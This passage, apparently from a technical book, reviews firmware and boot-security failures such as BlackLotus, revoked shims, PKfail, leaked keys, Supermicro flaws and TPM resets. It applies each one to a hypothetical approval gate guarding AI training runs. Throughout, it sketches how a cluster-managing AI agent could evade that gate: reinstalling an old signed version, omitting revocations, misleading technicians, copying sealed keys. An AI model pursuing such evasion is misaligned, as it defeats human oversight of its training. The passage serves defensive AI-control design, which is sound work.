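BootHole was a research finding, but criminals were soon selling malware that relied on the same weakness in revocation. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) analysed this malware, BlackLotus, which takes over a PC before Windows starts. Its developer had advertised it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. It worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot switched on, and ESET called it the first publicly known malware of its kind to do so.

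BlackLotus exploited a flaw in the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022 but had not added the old boot managers to dbx. The malware brought a genuine old copy with it, and the firmware accepted the copy because Microsoft's signature on it was still valid. Updating a machine's own boot manager therefore did not protect it while its firmware still accepted vulnerable versions.

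Affected machines still reported that Secure Boot was on and enforcing. In the terms used earlier for Anderson's memory register, the check was present but no longer authoritative.

There were too many old boot managers to fit them all in dbx. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned that the malware's developers could therefore quickly switch to a vulnerable bootloader that was not on the list. The agency rejected some organisations' description of the malware as "unstoppable", but it also thought that the published patches could give a false sense of security.

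In May 2023 Microsoft tried to block old boot managers by version number. Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, reported that the company had since found several ways around the block. Microsoft therefore decided to revoke the 2011 certificate under which it had signed every Windows boot manager. Once each machine had a new boot manager signed under a 2023 certificate, a single entry in dbx would block all the old ones, vulnerable or not.

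That revocation is still optional. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) has been through several phases since it first appeared, but as of August 2026, more than four years after the original patch, it gave no date for making the change automatic. The problems it describes explain much of the delay. Once a machine has applied the revocation, its owner cannot undo it while still using Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk. Existing installation and recovery drives stop working. Some firmware fails to process the update, and some virtual machines would no longer start after it.

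The known harm from BlackLotus was limited. ESET found few samples and inferred that not many criminals had begun to use it. An attacker also needed administrator rights or physical access first, but this requirement offers limited reassurance because Secure Boot is partly meant to stop administrators from tampering with the start-up.

### Revoking versions instead of files

After BootHole, the shim's developers and Microsoft worked out a more compact method, Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot program carries a label, covered by its signature, that gives the program's name and a generation number. Developers raise the number whenever they release an important security fix. The machine stores a minimum number for each program, and the shim will not load a program whose number is lower.

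Suppose the minimum for GRUB is 3 when someone finds a serious flaw. Every distribution releases a fixed version with the number 4, and the shim project raises the minimum to 4. All older copies now fail the check, no matter how many organisations built them, and the stored policy stays the same length.

The specification also covers the case where one company gets the fix wrong and its flawed copies already have the number 4. SBAT gives that company's product a second, separate number, which can rise from 1 to 2 without forcing anyone else to release new software. When a later flaw raises the general minimum to 5, the extra entry can be removed because the flawed copies will fail the general check.

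SBAT does not replace certificate checks, and it can cause the same kind of disruption as a dbx update. Burmashev (2024), in *SBAT revocation mechanism and managing it in Linux distributions*, mentions that updates in 2024 broke start-up on some machines with two operating systems. SBAT's main weakness is that the check takes place in the shim, where the designers put it because changing the firmware of machines already in use would have taken years. Only shims from version 15.3 onwards contain the check. An older shim reads neither the stored minimum nor the label, so it will load a GRUB 2 that SBAT has banned.

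A recent shim also checks its own number and can refuse to run. An old shim can't, so it remains usable until somebody adds it to dbx. Microsoft has since built a similar version check into the Windows boot manager, but it has the same limitation because the boot managers that most need rejecting predate the check.

### Eleven forgotten shims

In February 2026 ESET reported 11 such shims to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and companies handle security flaws before they are made public. Microsoft had signed all 11, which were built from version 0.9 of the shim or earlier. Microsoft revoked them on June 9, and ESET published its account in July.

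The CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists, among other products, old releases of Red Hat, Oracle and openSUSE Linux, a disk-wiping tool, a PC diagnostics package, and the exam software of Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. A machine could be at risk without having any of these products installed. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many manufacturers, stated that none of its products contained the shims but that machines built on its firmware would load them.

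Each shim also accepted other programs, from fewer than ten for specialised software to nearly a hundred for a well-known distribution. Many of these programs were old and probably had published flaws. An attacker did not have to discover a new flaw, because the shims themselves also had known defects. The shim project had fixed and publicly described one of these defects about ten years earlier, but it had no entry in the public vulnerability database until ESET's report.

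This time the faulty assumption was that somebody knew which shims were still approved. Since 2017, volunteers and vendors have reviewed shims in a public repository before Microsoft signs them, so each one has a record. ESET reports that earlier shims have no such record and that nobody can reliably say how many remain.

Schneier (2026), in *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot*, quotes a press report that Secure Boot had been trivial to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. That is about right for an attacker who already had administrator rights and knew about one of these shims. Secure Boot still gave some protection in that time. An attacker had to find a suitable signed program, and malware that worked on an up-to-date machine was rare enough in 2023 for BlackLotus to be a first. But that protection depended partly on attackers not having looked for such programs, so it is weak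 against an AI agent that can read every old software archive in a few days.

### Why expiry did not solve the problem

Microsoft's 2011 certificate for other companies' boot software, under which all 11 shims were signed, expired on June 27, 2026. UEFI firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a program. As long as the certificate is in db and not in dbx, the firmware still accepts every program validly signed under it, except those that dbx lists by hash. Microsoft kept signing new programs with the certificate until the day it expired, since machines would continue to accept them.

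It makes sense for firmware to ignore a certificate's expiry date. If firmware enforced the date, any Linux machine that relied on a shim signed under the old certificate would have failed to start on June 28. But ignoring the date also means that a certificate's expiry does not withdraw approval.

The expiry did make revocation harder. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) lists another certificate that expired three days earlier, the one Microsoft used to sign changes to db and dbx. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a machine without the 2023 replacements still starts and runs normally and installs ordinary Windows updates, but it can no longer receive new revocations. It therefore goes on accepting the old programs even when new flaws are discovered in them.

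### A tool with nothing wrong with it

In all the cases so far, the approved program had a defect. In September 2026 the CERT Coordination Center described a case in which the program, the UEFI Shell, worked as designed. Engineers use this command-line tool to service or debug a machine before its operating system starts. It can read and change the machine's memory directly, and many manufacturers build it into their firmware.

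Manufacturers knew the shell was dangerous, so many removed it from the start-up options whenever Secure Boot was on. They assumed that hiding the shell was as safe as leaving it out. Stas Lyakhov of Eclypsium found that anyone who could edit those options could get around the restriction and then use the shell to switch off protections in memory. Insyde, a firmware supplier, said the problem affected only customers who had put the shell in a part of the firmware that is allowed to run without a signature.

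The CERT Coordination Center's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (2026) lists four suppliers as affected (American Megatrends, Cisco, GIGABYTE and Insyde) and two as unaffected. The status of the other 16 was unknown. The fix is a firmware update from each manufacturer, which many organisations handle separately from ordinary software updates.

A formal proof would not have helped, because the shell could have fully met its specification. The mistake was to leave a general-purpose tool for changing memory among the programs the machine would run.

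### An old gate with a valid signature

Suppose the company's first version of the gate has the flaw described earlier, which lets one approval start any number of runs. Engineers find the flaw, write version 2, prove that it counts each signature only once, and sign it. Version 1's signature is still valid. The agent installs software and restarts machines on the cluster, so it has the administrator rights that the attackers in these cases needed. If the agent reinstalls version 1, the firmware will accept its signature and start it.

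Version 1 even satisfies the second condition as first stated, because people examined the code, although they missed the flaw. The condition should therefore require that the code that runs after power-on is code that people still approve. To meet it, the company has to control how approval is withdrawn as well as how it is given.

The company has a much easier task than Microsoft. It has one gate, a handful of versions and perhaps a few machines, so it doesn't have to accept whatever the rest of the industry has signed. It could remove the usual certificates from the gate's machine and put the hash of the current version in db. Replacing that hash would approve version 2 and withdraw version 1 in one step, without using dbx. If the machine has add-in cards, their firmware still needs approval, but Microsoft's 2023 certificates separate such firmware from other companies' bootloaders, so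 the company could accept the firmware without accepting the bootloaders.

The NSA tried something like this in an internal pilot, relying only on its own certificates and hashes. This stopped threats such as BootHole and BlackLotus before anyone had discovered them. The agency does not recommend the approach to most organisations because it takes too much administrative work and can be automated on only a narrow range of machines. The work is probably worth it for a single machine that guards every training run.

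One remaining problem would be that a revocation has no effect until somebody installs it, and in the cluster the agent installs the updates. If the agent leaves out a revocation, version 1 keeps running and no alarm goes off. The NSA points out that Secure Boot has no built-in way to report its state to an outside party, so an approver in another city would not see that the revocation was missing. A person would have to install it at the machine or have some independent way to check that it was installed.

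The company will also want a spare copy of the gate in case the machine fails, and the spare may well be an old version stored on a drive. If the machine rejects it, no new run can start until somebody prepares a current copy, which is inconvenient but safe. If the company makes an exception for the spare, the agent can use that exception too.

The signed plans raise the same issue. If somebody approves a run on Monday and has second thoughts on Tuesday, the agent still has a valid signature. The company could put an expiry date on each approval, but this would only help if the gate, unlike UEFI firmware, refuses expired ones. The gate would then need a clock that the agent cannot set.

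## Failures of the permanent keys and code at the root

A machine can reject a withdrawn bootloader because the firmware beneath it still works and can check it against an editable list. Nothing lies beneath the root of trust, so nobody can withdraw it this way. Designers could let people change the root after the machine leaves the factory, but an attacker who gets the same access could then change it too. Making the root permanent avoids this risk, but any flaws in it then remain for the life of the chip.

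Designers usually make the first code and the first key permanent. In the cluster, the agent may be able to rewrite every disk and most of the firmware, but it can't rewrite a chip's circuits.

### How a chip makes code and keys permanent

A processor first runs read-only code called the boot ROM. The chipmaker builds this code into the chip as a physical pattern, so every chip of the same design has the same code. A fix to the code helps only chips made afterwards.

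Keys often go into fuses instead, because companies that buy the same chip need different keys. A fuse stores one bit and can change only once, say from 0 to 1. The computer's manufacturer burns in a hash of its public key, which takes less space than the key itself. At start-up the firmware supplies the full key, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, the chip uses the key to check the firmware's signature.

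An attacker who could burn more fuses still could not install a key of their own. About half the bits of a 256-bit hash are already 1 and can't go back to 0. The attacker would need a key whose hash has a 1 in all those places, which happens by chance about once in 2¹²⁸ tries.

### A flaw in Apple's boot ROM

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a memory error in the boot ROM of Apple's processors. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, list every processor from the A5 to the A11 as vulnerable, which covers iPhones from the 4S to the X and some iPads, watches and other devices. The exploit let an attacker run any code at the point where the device should start checking signatures. The boot ROM is read-only, so Apple could not correct it with an update, and the only certain remedy was a new device.

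To use checkm8, an attacker had to connect the device to a computer, and a restart undid any changes to the device's software. The attacker also could not access data protected by the owner's PIN or fingerprint. These limits made checkm8 much less dangerous to the public than its permanence suggests.

Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to phones with an A12 or newer processor. In June 2026 the research firm Paradigm Shift published another unpatchable flaw, usbliter8, in the A12 and A13. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the flaw appears to be in the USB controller's hardware, not Apple's software. The A11 is unaffected because its USB driver works around the problem, and Apple configured a memory protection correctly from the A14 on. Security Affairs' *usbliter8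 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* reports that this attack also needs physical access.

The 2019 advice was still good, since people who followed it went almost seven years without a publicly known flaw of this kind. A formal proof of the boot ROM's code might well have missed the second flaw, because such proofs usually assume that the hardware works, as seL4's proofs do.

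For the cluster, a locked cage around the gate's machine would block both attacks, as long as the people who can open it don't take instructions from the agent. The agent already decides which broken machines to take out of service, so a technician might not question a request to unplug one more and connect it to a laptop.

### Test keys in finished products

The platform key, which controls the other Secure Boot keys, is usually in memory that a firmware update can rewrite. In 2024 Binarly found that some machines had a platform key named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". American Megatrends (AMI) supplied the key for development and expected each manufacturer to replace it with its own. Many didn't, and the private half of one test key had leaked in 2023. Anyone with that private half could bypass Secure Boot on the machines that used that test key.

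This failure, known as PKfail, affected about 10% of the firmware that Binarly examined, according to Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*. *UEFI Secure Boot*, from heise online, reports more than 900 affected computers, evidently counting models. Candid.Technology's *UEFI Secure Boot not secure* dates the earliest affected firmware to May 2012 and the latest to June 2024. The conference talk *PKfail* (2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of the 10,095 firmware images that owners sent to Binarly's test site.

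Everyone assumed that someone else would replace the test key. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that suppliers share firmware components across many manufacturers, and that no automatic check kept test keys out of finished products. A simple search for the words "do not trust" would have caught many of these keys. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor of AMI, said that every independent firmware supplier has had a customer who failed to replace the test keys.

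The repair worked fairly well because the key could be replaced. Manufacturers released updates, and Microsoft and its partners published a tool for installing a new platform key. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among those released that year. Older machines were harder to fix, and Intel said it no longer supported its affected products.

AMD made a similar mistake in its processors, which check the signatures on updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor runs a program. Google's security team found that AMD had built the check around an example key printed in a NIST publication. An attacker with high privileges could forge an update that the processor would accept and change what its instructions did. AMD released microcode updates to fix the flaw.

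### Leaked keys that the hardware still accepts

Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) describes how Intel's Boot Guard verifies firmware. The chipset's fuses store a hash of the computer manufacturer's root key. That key signs a short file containing the hash of a second key, and the second key signs another file containing the hash of the first block of firmware. Someone who has both private keys can sign altered firmware, and Boot Guard will accept it.

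In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the computer manufacturer MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its data, including four private Boot Guard keys. Matrosov and Pagani counted 116 affected MSI devices, while Binarly counted 166 products in its 2023 analysis. Binarly also checked the firmware images on MSI's website and concluded that nobody had planted malicious code in them.

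Intel told ServeTheHome that the system manufacturer, not Intel, generates these keys (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). Boot Guard therefore depended on how well each manufacturer protected its keys, and MSI had stored its keys where an intruder could copy them along with the source code.

MSI can make new keys, but a machine with the old hash in its fuses can't easily be made to accept them. Binarly expected revocation to take years where the design allowed it at all, and firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked Boot Guard keys. Besides the MSI leak, a public code repository exposed five such keys in 2022, and a firmware update for Clevo laptops exposed two more in 2025. Matrosov and Pagani found the Clevo keys in use in 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

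PKfail was the more careless mistake and affected far more products, but it was much easier to repair. The root key in the MSI machines was permanent, which protected it from tampering but also prevented MSI from replacing it.

### Supermicro's management controllers

A root can have sound code and a secret key and still fail because it checks the wrong thing. Most servers have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely switch the server on and off, monitor its temperature and reinstall its software. An agent that runs a cluster would probably use these controllers all day. Whoever controls one can take over the server's main operating system.

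Nvidia's security researchers found that administrators of some Supermicro controllers could install firmware that Supermicro had not approved. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. In September, Binarly reported a way around the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro boards. The second flaw also defeated the controller's hardware root of trust.

Before installing new firmware, the controller hashed the parts that Supermicro had signed and compared the result with Supermicro's signature. It found those parts by reading a table inside the new firmware, so whoever prepared the firmware could influence which bytes the controller checked. The controller could therefore run code that the signature did not cover, even though the signature was valid. In the cluster, the equivalent would be a plan for a training run in which the agent lists the lines that the approver's signature covers.

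The hardware root should have caught the false firmware at the next start-up, but it checked only the bootloader, not the operating-system kernel that the bootloader started. Binarly had earlier found a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST" in use on some Supermicro controllers. Supermicro had replied that further logic also checked the firmware against production keys, but the new flaws were in checks of that kind.

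Supermicro's next two fixes also failed. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) describes how Binarly bypassed them before Supermicro released working versions in January 2026. The repair took more than a year and three rounds of updates. In its bulletin for the last round, Supermicro lists more than 120 boards and management modules and says it knows of no malicious use.

Ivanov considers the flaws fixed but has two concerns. Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the signatures on old, flawed versions are still valid, and only other checks stop someone from reinstalling them. On the newer boards, Supermicro put the additional check in the controller's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that did the earlier checking. An attacker who already controls that operating system might be able to skip the check.

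This case weakens the argument that a changeable root is safer because people can repair it. Supermicro changed its checking code three times, but for a year each repair left a security hole. A company with a permanent root has only one chance to get the check right, so it has a strong reason to spend longer on it.

### When the mathematics gets old

A signature scheme is secure because forging a signature requires solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. For the widely used RSA scheme, the problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number. Designers choose the size of that number based on the best factoring methods known at the time, with a margin for progress. But a server or an industrial controller may stay in use for ten or twenty years, and somebody may find a better method in that time. A large quantum computer would also break RSA and the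 elliptic-curve schemes that many newer chips use.

If that happens, anyone who can run the new method can compute the private key from the public one and sign firmware for every machine that still accepts that key. Unlike a website, a boot ROM that supports only RSA can't switch to another scheme through a software update.

In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had designed to resist quantum computers and that was under consideration as a US standard. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model's attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but they would have to double in size to regain their intended strength, which removed much of HAWK's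 appeal.

Work on the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing costs, after human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check an attack like this by running it against a weaker version of the scheme. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

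No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace any hardware. The review process worked, but a chipmaker that had put HAWK into a boot ROM early to prepare for quantum computers could not have fixed the mistake. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in the same series of competitions.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found that some cryptographic methods the internet relies on are weaker than experts had believed. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's software, so they have been there from the start. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

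The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, say how much an attack would cost, or mention firmware or keys in hardware. The affected algorithms are probably public-key ones, because those are what the post-quantum standards replace, and firmware signatures use public-key algorithms. But there is no public information on whether any particular root of trust is at risk. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048. That would be good news for UEFI machines, since RSA-2048 is the recommended format for their platform keys, but chips that use elliptic curves could still be at risk.

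### How far post-quantum firmware signing has come

Firmware can use a conservative kind of post-quantum signature that relies only on a hash function. In the simplest version, the signer prepares two secret random strings for each bit of the message's hash and publishes the hashes of all the strings. To sign, the signer reveals one string from each pair, chosen by whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed strings and comparing the results with the published hashes. To sign a different message, a forger would have to find strings that produce the other published hashes.

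Each set of strings can safely sign only one message, so practical schemes combine many sets under a single public key. Some, such as LMS, require the signer to keep an exact count of the sets already used. NIST's SLH-DSA needs no count, but its smallest signature takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 256 for RSA-2048. Neither drawback matters much for firmware, because a manufacturer signs it rarely and a machine checks it mainly when starting or updating.

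The standards are therefore ready, but much of the equipment is not. On December 2, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to prioritize firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because their algorithms may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. It also told them to plan to replace hardware where necessary. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that a deadline under CNSA 2.0, the agency's set of approved algorithms, falls on January 1, 2027. The NSA's announcement gives no figure for how many machines already check post-quantum signatures.

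The agency also wants systems to support "cryptographic agility", the ability to change algorithms later. This brings back the original dilemma for a root of trust, because if its algorithms can be changed, somebody can change the root. A chipmaker can partly avoid the problem by building in two signature schemes based on different mathematics, such as RSA and a hash-based scheme. If the root requires a valid signature under both, a forger has to break both.

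### Ways to soften the dilemma

The same reasoning supports using several independent roots, but only if all of them have to approve. Suppose each root has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting bad firmware. With two independent roots, the chance falls to 0.25% if both must approve, but rises to almost 10% if either can approve alone. Requiring agreement also lets a single broken root stop the machine from starting, which is acceptable for the gate.

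Real roots of trust are seldom independent of one another. The MSI thieves got four Boot Guard keys at once because MSI had not kept them separate, and Binarly found Intel and Supermicro products that relied on the same leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani describe a related trade-off, in which a small number of platform keys is easier to guard but a leak affects more machines. In the firmware they examined, Acer used six platform keys and Lenovo used 154.

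Replaceable keys would have helped MSI more. A manufacturer can burn the hashes of several keys into fuses, use one key and lock the others away. If the first key leaks, burning one more fuse withdraws it. Burning other fuses can raise the minimum firmware version that the machine will accept, which is called rollback protection. Burned fuses can't be reset, so an attacker can't restore a withdrawn key or an old version.

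But a chip has a limited number of fuses, and someone must have the authority to burn them. An attacker with that authority could withdraw every good key and disable the machine. Replaceable keys also can't fix a flaw in the boot ROM. Some chips reserve space for small patches to the ROM, but whoever can approve a patch can change the root.

Two projects publish their designs so that outsiders can find flaws before the factory makes them permanent. Google and the non-profit company lowRISC launched OpenTitan, a design for a separate security chip, in 2019. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a block that chipmakers build into data-centre processors, in 2022. Both designs now support post-quantum signatures for firmware, and both let the machine's owner help approve firmware alongside the chip's manufacturer. In the cluster, the root under the gate would otherwise belong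 entirely to another company.

Open designs probably reduce mistakes, but the evidence from software is mixed. GRUB 2's source code was public, and almost every signed version still contained the BootHole flaw. Publishing a design also doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it. A flaw in a widely shared design would affect many companies' chips at once.

The company in the example needs only a few machines for the gate, an advantage that Apple and MSI lacked. It can choose a permanent root and replace the hardware if someone finds a flaw, which would take a new machine and perhaps a day without new training runs. This works only if a person, not the agent, orders and installs the replacement, and only for flaws the company hears about. If a key is stolen or a flaw is unpublished, the gate's machine still starts normally and every signature check passes.

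## Measured boot and the record of what was loaded

Measured boot keeps a record of the code a machine loads. Before starting the next piece of code, each piece records that code's hash, called a measurement. Measured boot doesn't block any code, whereas secure boot blocks code that fails a signature check but keeps no record of what it accepts. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key would pass the signature check, but its hash would differ from that of the genuine firmware, so anyone who compared the record with the expected values could detect it.

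The record is kept in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware module that stores measurements and keys and signs reports about them. The current standard, TPM 2.0, defines 24 measurement registers, numbered 0 to 23, according to *PRA-TLS* (2026). TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* lists what these registers cover on PCs, including the firmware in register 0, the boot manager in register 4 and the Secure Boot policy in register 7.

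### The extend rule

A program can't write a value of its choice into the registers that record start-up. It can only "extend" one of them, which replaces the old value by this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. Each of these registers starts at zero when the machine powers on.

Suppose a toy version of H multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 35 for the bootloader and 48 for the gate.

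| Start-up | After first stage | After second stage | After third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, bootloader, gate | 12 | 19 | 81 |
| The same, with an altered bootloader (36) | 12 | 20 | 88 |
| Firmware, gate, bootloader | 12 | 32 | 59 |

Changing one stage or swapping two gives a different final value. The altered bootloader could report a false measurement for the gate, but the firmware recorded the 36 before the bootloader ran. To hide that record, the bootloader would have to find a measurement that brings the register back to 81. This is easy with the toy rule, where 41 works, but would take about 2²⁵⁶ tries with SHA-256. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, note that only a reset of the TPM returns a register to zero.

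### The event log and sealing

A final value that differs from the expected one shows that something changed, but not what. The firmware therefore keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements in order. The log is in ordinary memory, where an intruder can edit it. To check the log, a program starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each entry and compares the result with the register. If they match, the entries are the ones the TPM received, and they can be compared with reference values. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium behind the TPM standard, defines a format for these values in its *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024).

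The TPM can also act on the record by itself, through sealing. It encrypts a secret together with a list of register values, and later decrypts it only if the registers hold those values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way. If the start-up changes, the TPM withholds the key and BitLocker asks for a recovery key the owner has kept elsewhere. Once Windows has the disk key, it extends register 11, so the registers no longer match the list and programs that run later can't get the key from the TPM.

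In the cluster, the gate has so far held no secret. Suppose the company gives it a private key for signing the orders that switch processors on, and the processors accept only orders signed with that key. The company seals the key to the register values of version 2 of the gate. If the agent reinstalls version 1, the firmware may still accept version 1's signature and start it, but the TPM will not release the key, so version 1 can't switch any processors on.

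However, a sealed key is usually an encrypted file stored outside the TPM, where the agent can copy it. If the company used the same key with version 1 last year, the TPM will still decrypt the old file whenever version 1 runs. So the company needs a new signing key for each version of the gate, and the processors have to stop accepting the old one. This is also a form of revocation, but much smaller than Microsoft's.

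### Updates change the record

Any update to measured code changes the values, even if the new code is better. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* describes how GRUB measures every command it executes and every option it passes to the kernel, exactly as entered, so one extra option is enough to keep a sealed secret locked.

Before an update, operators can calculate the new register values and seal the secret to them. A sealing policy can also accept either of two sets of values, which helps while machines move from one version to the next. The recovery key restores access after a mistake, but it works whatever values the registers hold, so the company would have to keep it away from the agent.

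Another option is to seal the key to a register that changes less often. In the setup that Jacob and colleagues examined, BitLocker used registers 0, 2, 4 and 11, which include measurements of the firmware and boot manager. *Not Discrete Enough* (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, 2025) gives registers 7 and 11 as the default in Windows 11. Register 7 records the certificate that approved the boot manager, so it stays the same after an update signed under that certificate. It also stays the same if the machine loads an old, vulnerable boot manager signed under that certificate, which brings back the weakness that BlackLotus used. For the gate, the exact measurements are the better choice, because the company will rarely change a proved program and can seal a new key each time it does.

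### What the record leaves out

A matching record is evidence of which code the machine loaded, not of whether that code is sound. In November 2026, TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* described an exploit that relies entirely on software shipped with Windows and needs no malware. Measuring such software correctly doesn't remove its flaws. Likewise, the version of the gate that counted one approval many times would have produced an accurate record.

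Start-up measurements record the code as it was just before it ran. If an intruder later changes the gate in memory, those measurements stay the same. A verified kernel like seL4 guards against this, within the limits of its proof. Software can also keep extending a register while the machine runs. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) proposes this for signs of Rowhammer, an attack that alters memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. An intruder who takes over the kernel can block later entries but can't remove earlier ones, so the register will hold evidence of the attack only if the monitoring program recognises it before it succeeds.

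The third gap is at the start of the boot process. A TPM does not inspect anything itself, so the record depends on the first code that takes measurements, and that code may leave things out. In *A Bad Dream*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2018) found a Gigabyte motherboard whose firmware listed two measurements in the event log but, contrary to the standard, did not add them to the registers.

They found a more dangerous omission in tboot, an open-source program that starts a fresh chain of measurements after the machine is running. The chain covered tboot's code and fixed data but not its changeable data, which included the addresses of functions that tboot would call. An attacker could alter those addresses to redirect the program without changing its measurement. The researchers wrote a fix, and the project adopted it.

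### Registers that returned to zero

The extend rule protects the record only if the registers can't go back to zero while the machine is running. In the same study, Han and colleagues showed that the registers on many PCs could be reset this way.

The problem came from sleep mode, which can cut power to the TPM. The operating system is supposed to tell the TPM to save its registers before sleep. Under the older TPM 1.2 standard, a TPM with no saved values to restore stopped working until the next restart. TPM 2.0 left the firmware to take "corrective action" without clearly specifying what that action was. Some machines therefore woke with empty registers, and an attacker who controlled the operating system could fill them with the values of a normal start-up.

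All six TPM 2.0 machines in the test had this flaw, and none of the five with TPM 1.2 did. One Dell model was tested with both versions on the same firmware, so the newer standard had made it less secure. *BitLeaker* (Han, 2019) reported that the flaw also affected TPMs built into processor firmware. Intel and Dell were preparing firmware fixes when the 2018 paper appeared. Disabling sleep mode, which a machine that guards training runs does not need, also blocks the attack.

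Separate TPM chips have a related weakness that is harder to repair. Someone with access to the motherboard can reset the chip without restarting the computer. A researcher discovered this in 2004 on a TPM 1.1, and Werling and colleagues repeated it on a laptop and a workstation with TPM 2.0. On each they reproduced the expected values and decrypted the disk with less than ten minutes of physical access. They also cite 2024 research that reset such chips through software alone. That attack matters more for the cluster because the agent would not need a technician's help.

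These attacks work without breaking the hash function. The measurements of a normal start-up are predictable, so anyone who can reset the registers to zero can enter the same measurements again. Requiring a PIN or password stops the attack on BitLocker, because a correct record is no longer enough to release the key.

### Secrets that escaped from the TPM

Sealing also requires the TPM to keep its own secrets. For years, buyers relied on certification laboratories to check this, but certified chips turned out to have serious flaws.

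A software library on Infineon chips generated RSA keys from primes with a recognisable structure instead of random ones, which made it feasible to calculate the private key from the public one. Researchers at Masaryk University and two partner organisations discovered the flaw in 2017 by examining many keys, and named it ROCA. *Public disclosure*, from the university's cryptography centre, CRoCS, put the worst-case cost of calculating a private key at $76 for a 1024-bit key and about $40,000 for a 2048-bit key. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys, and *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Microsoft, Google and several computer manufacturers had released updates by the time of the announcement, but the updates did not strengthen existing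 keys, so owners of weak keys also had to replace them.

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, found that some TPMs leaked their keys through timing. For each elliptic-curve signature, the TPM picks a fresh secret number *k* and publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(H(*m*) + *dr*) mod *n*

Here *m* is the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve this for *d*. The vulnerable TPMs signed faster when *k* began with more zeros, so each timing revealed a little about *k*, and an attacker who timed enough signatures could recover the private key. Recovering it from an Intel firmware TPM took about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes. A certified STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 signatures, although its certification was supposed to cover timing leaks. By November 2019, Intel had issued a firmware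 update and STMicroelectronics had produced a corrected chip.

Seven years later, the same kind of mistake turned up in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, which TPM makers use as a starting point. The group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) lists every revision up to 2025 as affected. A second flaw, described in *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), let an attacker falsify the keys a TPM uses to authenticate its record to a remote party. Exploiting either flaw requires administrator rights, which the agent has on the cluster. Intel researchers reported both flaws, and AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* lists firmware fixes that the company sent to computer manufacturers between May and August 2026. Owners have to wait for each manufacturer to release an update.

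The security of a firmware TPM depends on the protected part of the processor where it runs. Jacob and colleagues attacked that part of AMD's processors by briefly disturbing the power supply, using equipment that cost less than $200. With practice, they needed two to three hours per machine. They obtained everything the TPM held, regardless of the register values. AMD could not fix this in existing chips, and the researchers did not expect a fix before the next processor generation.

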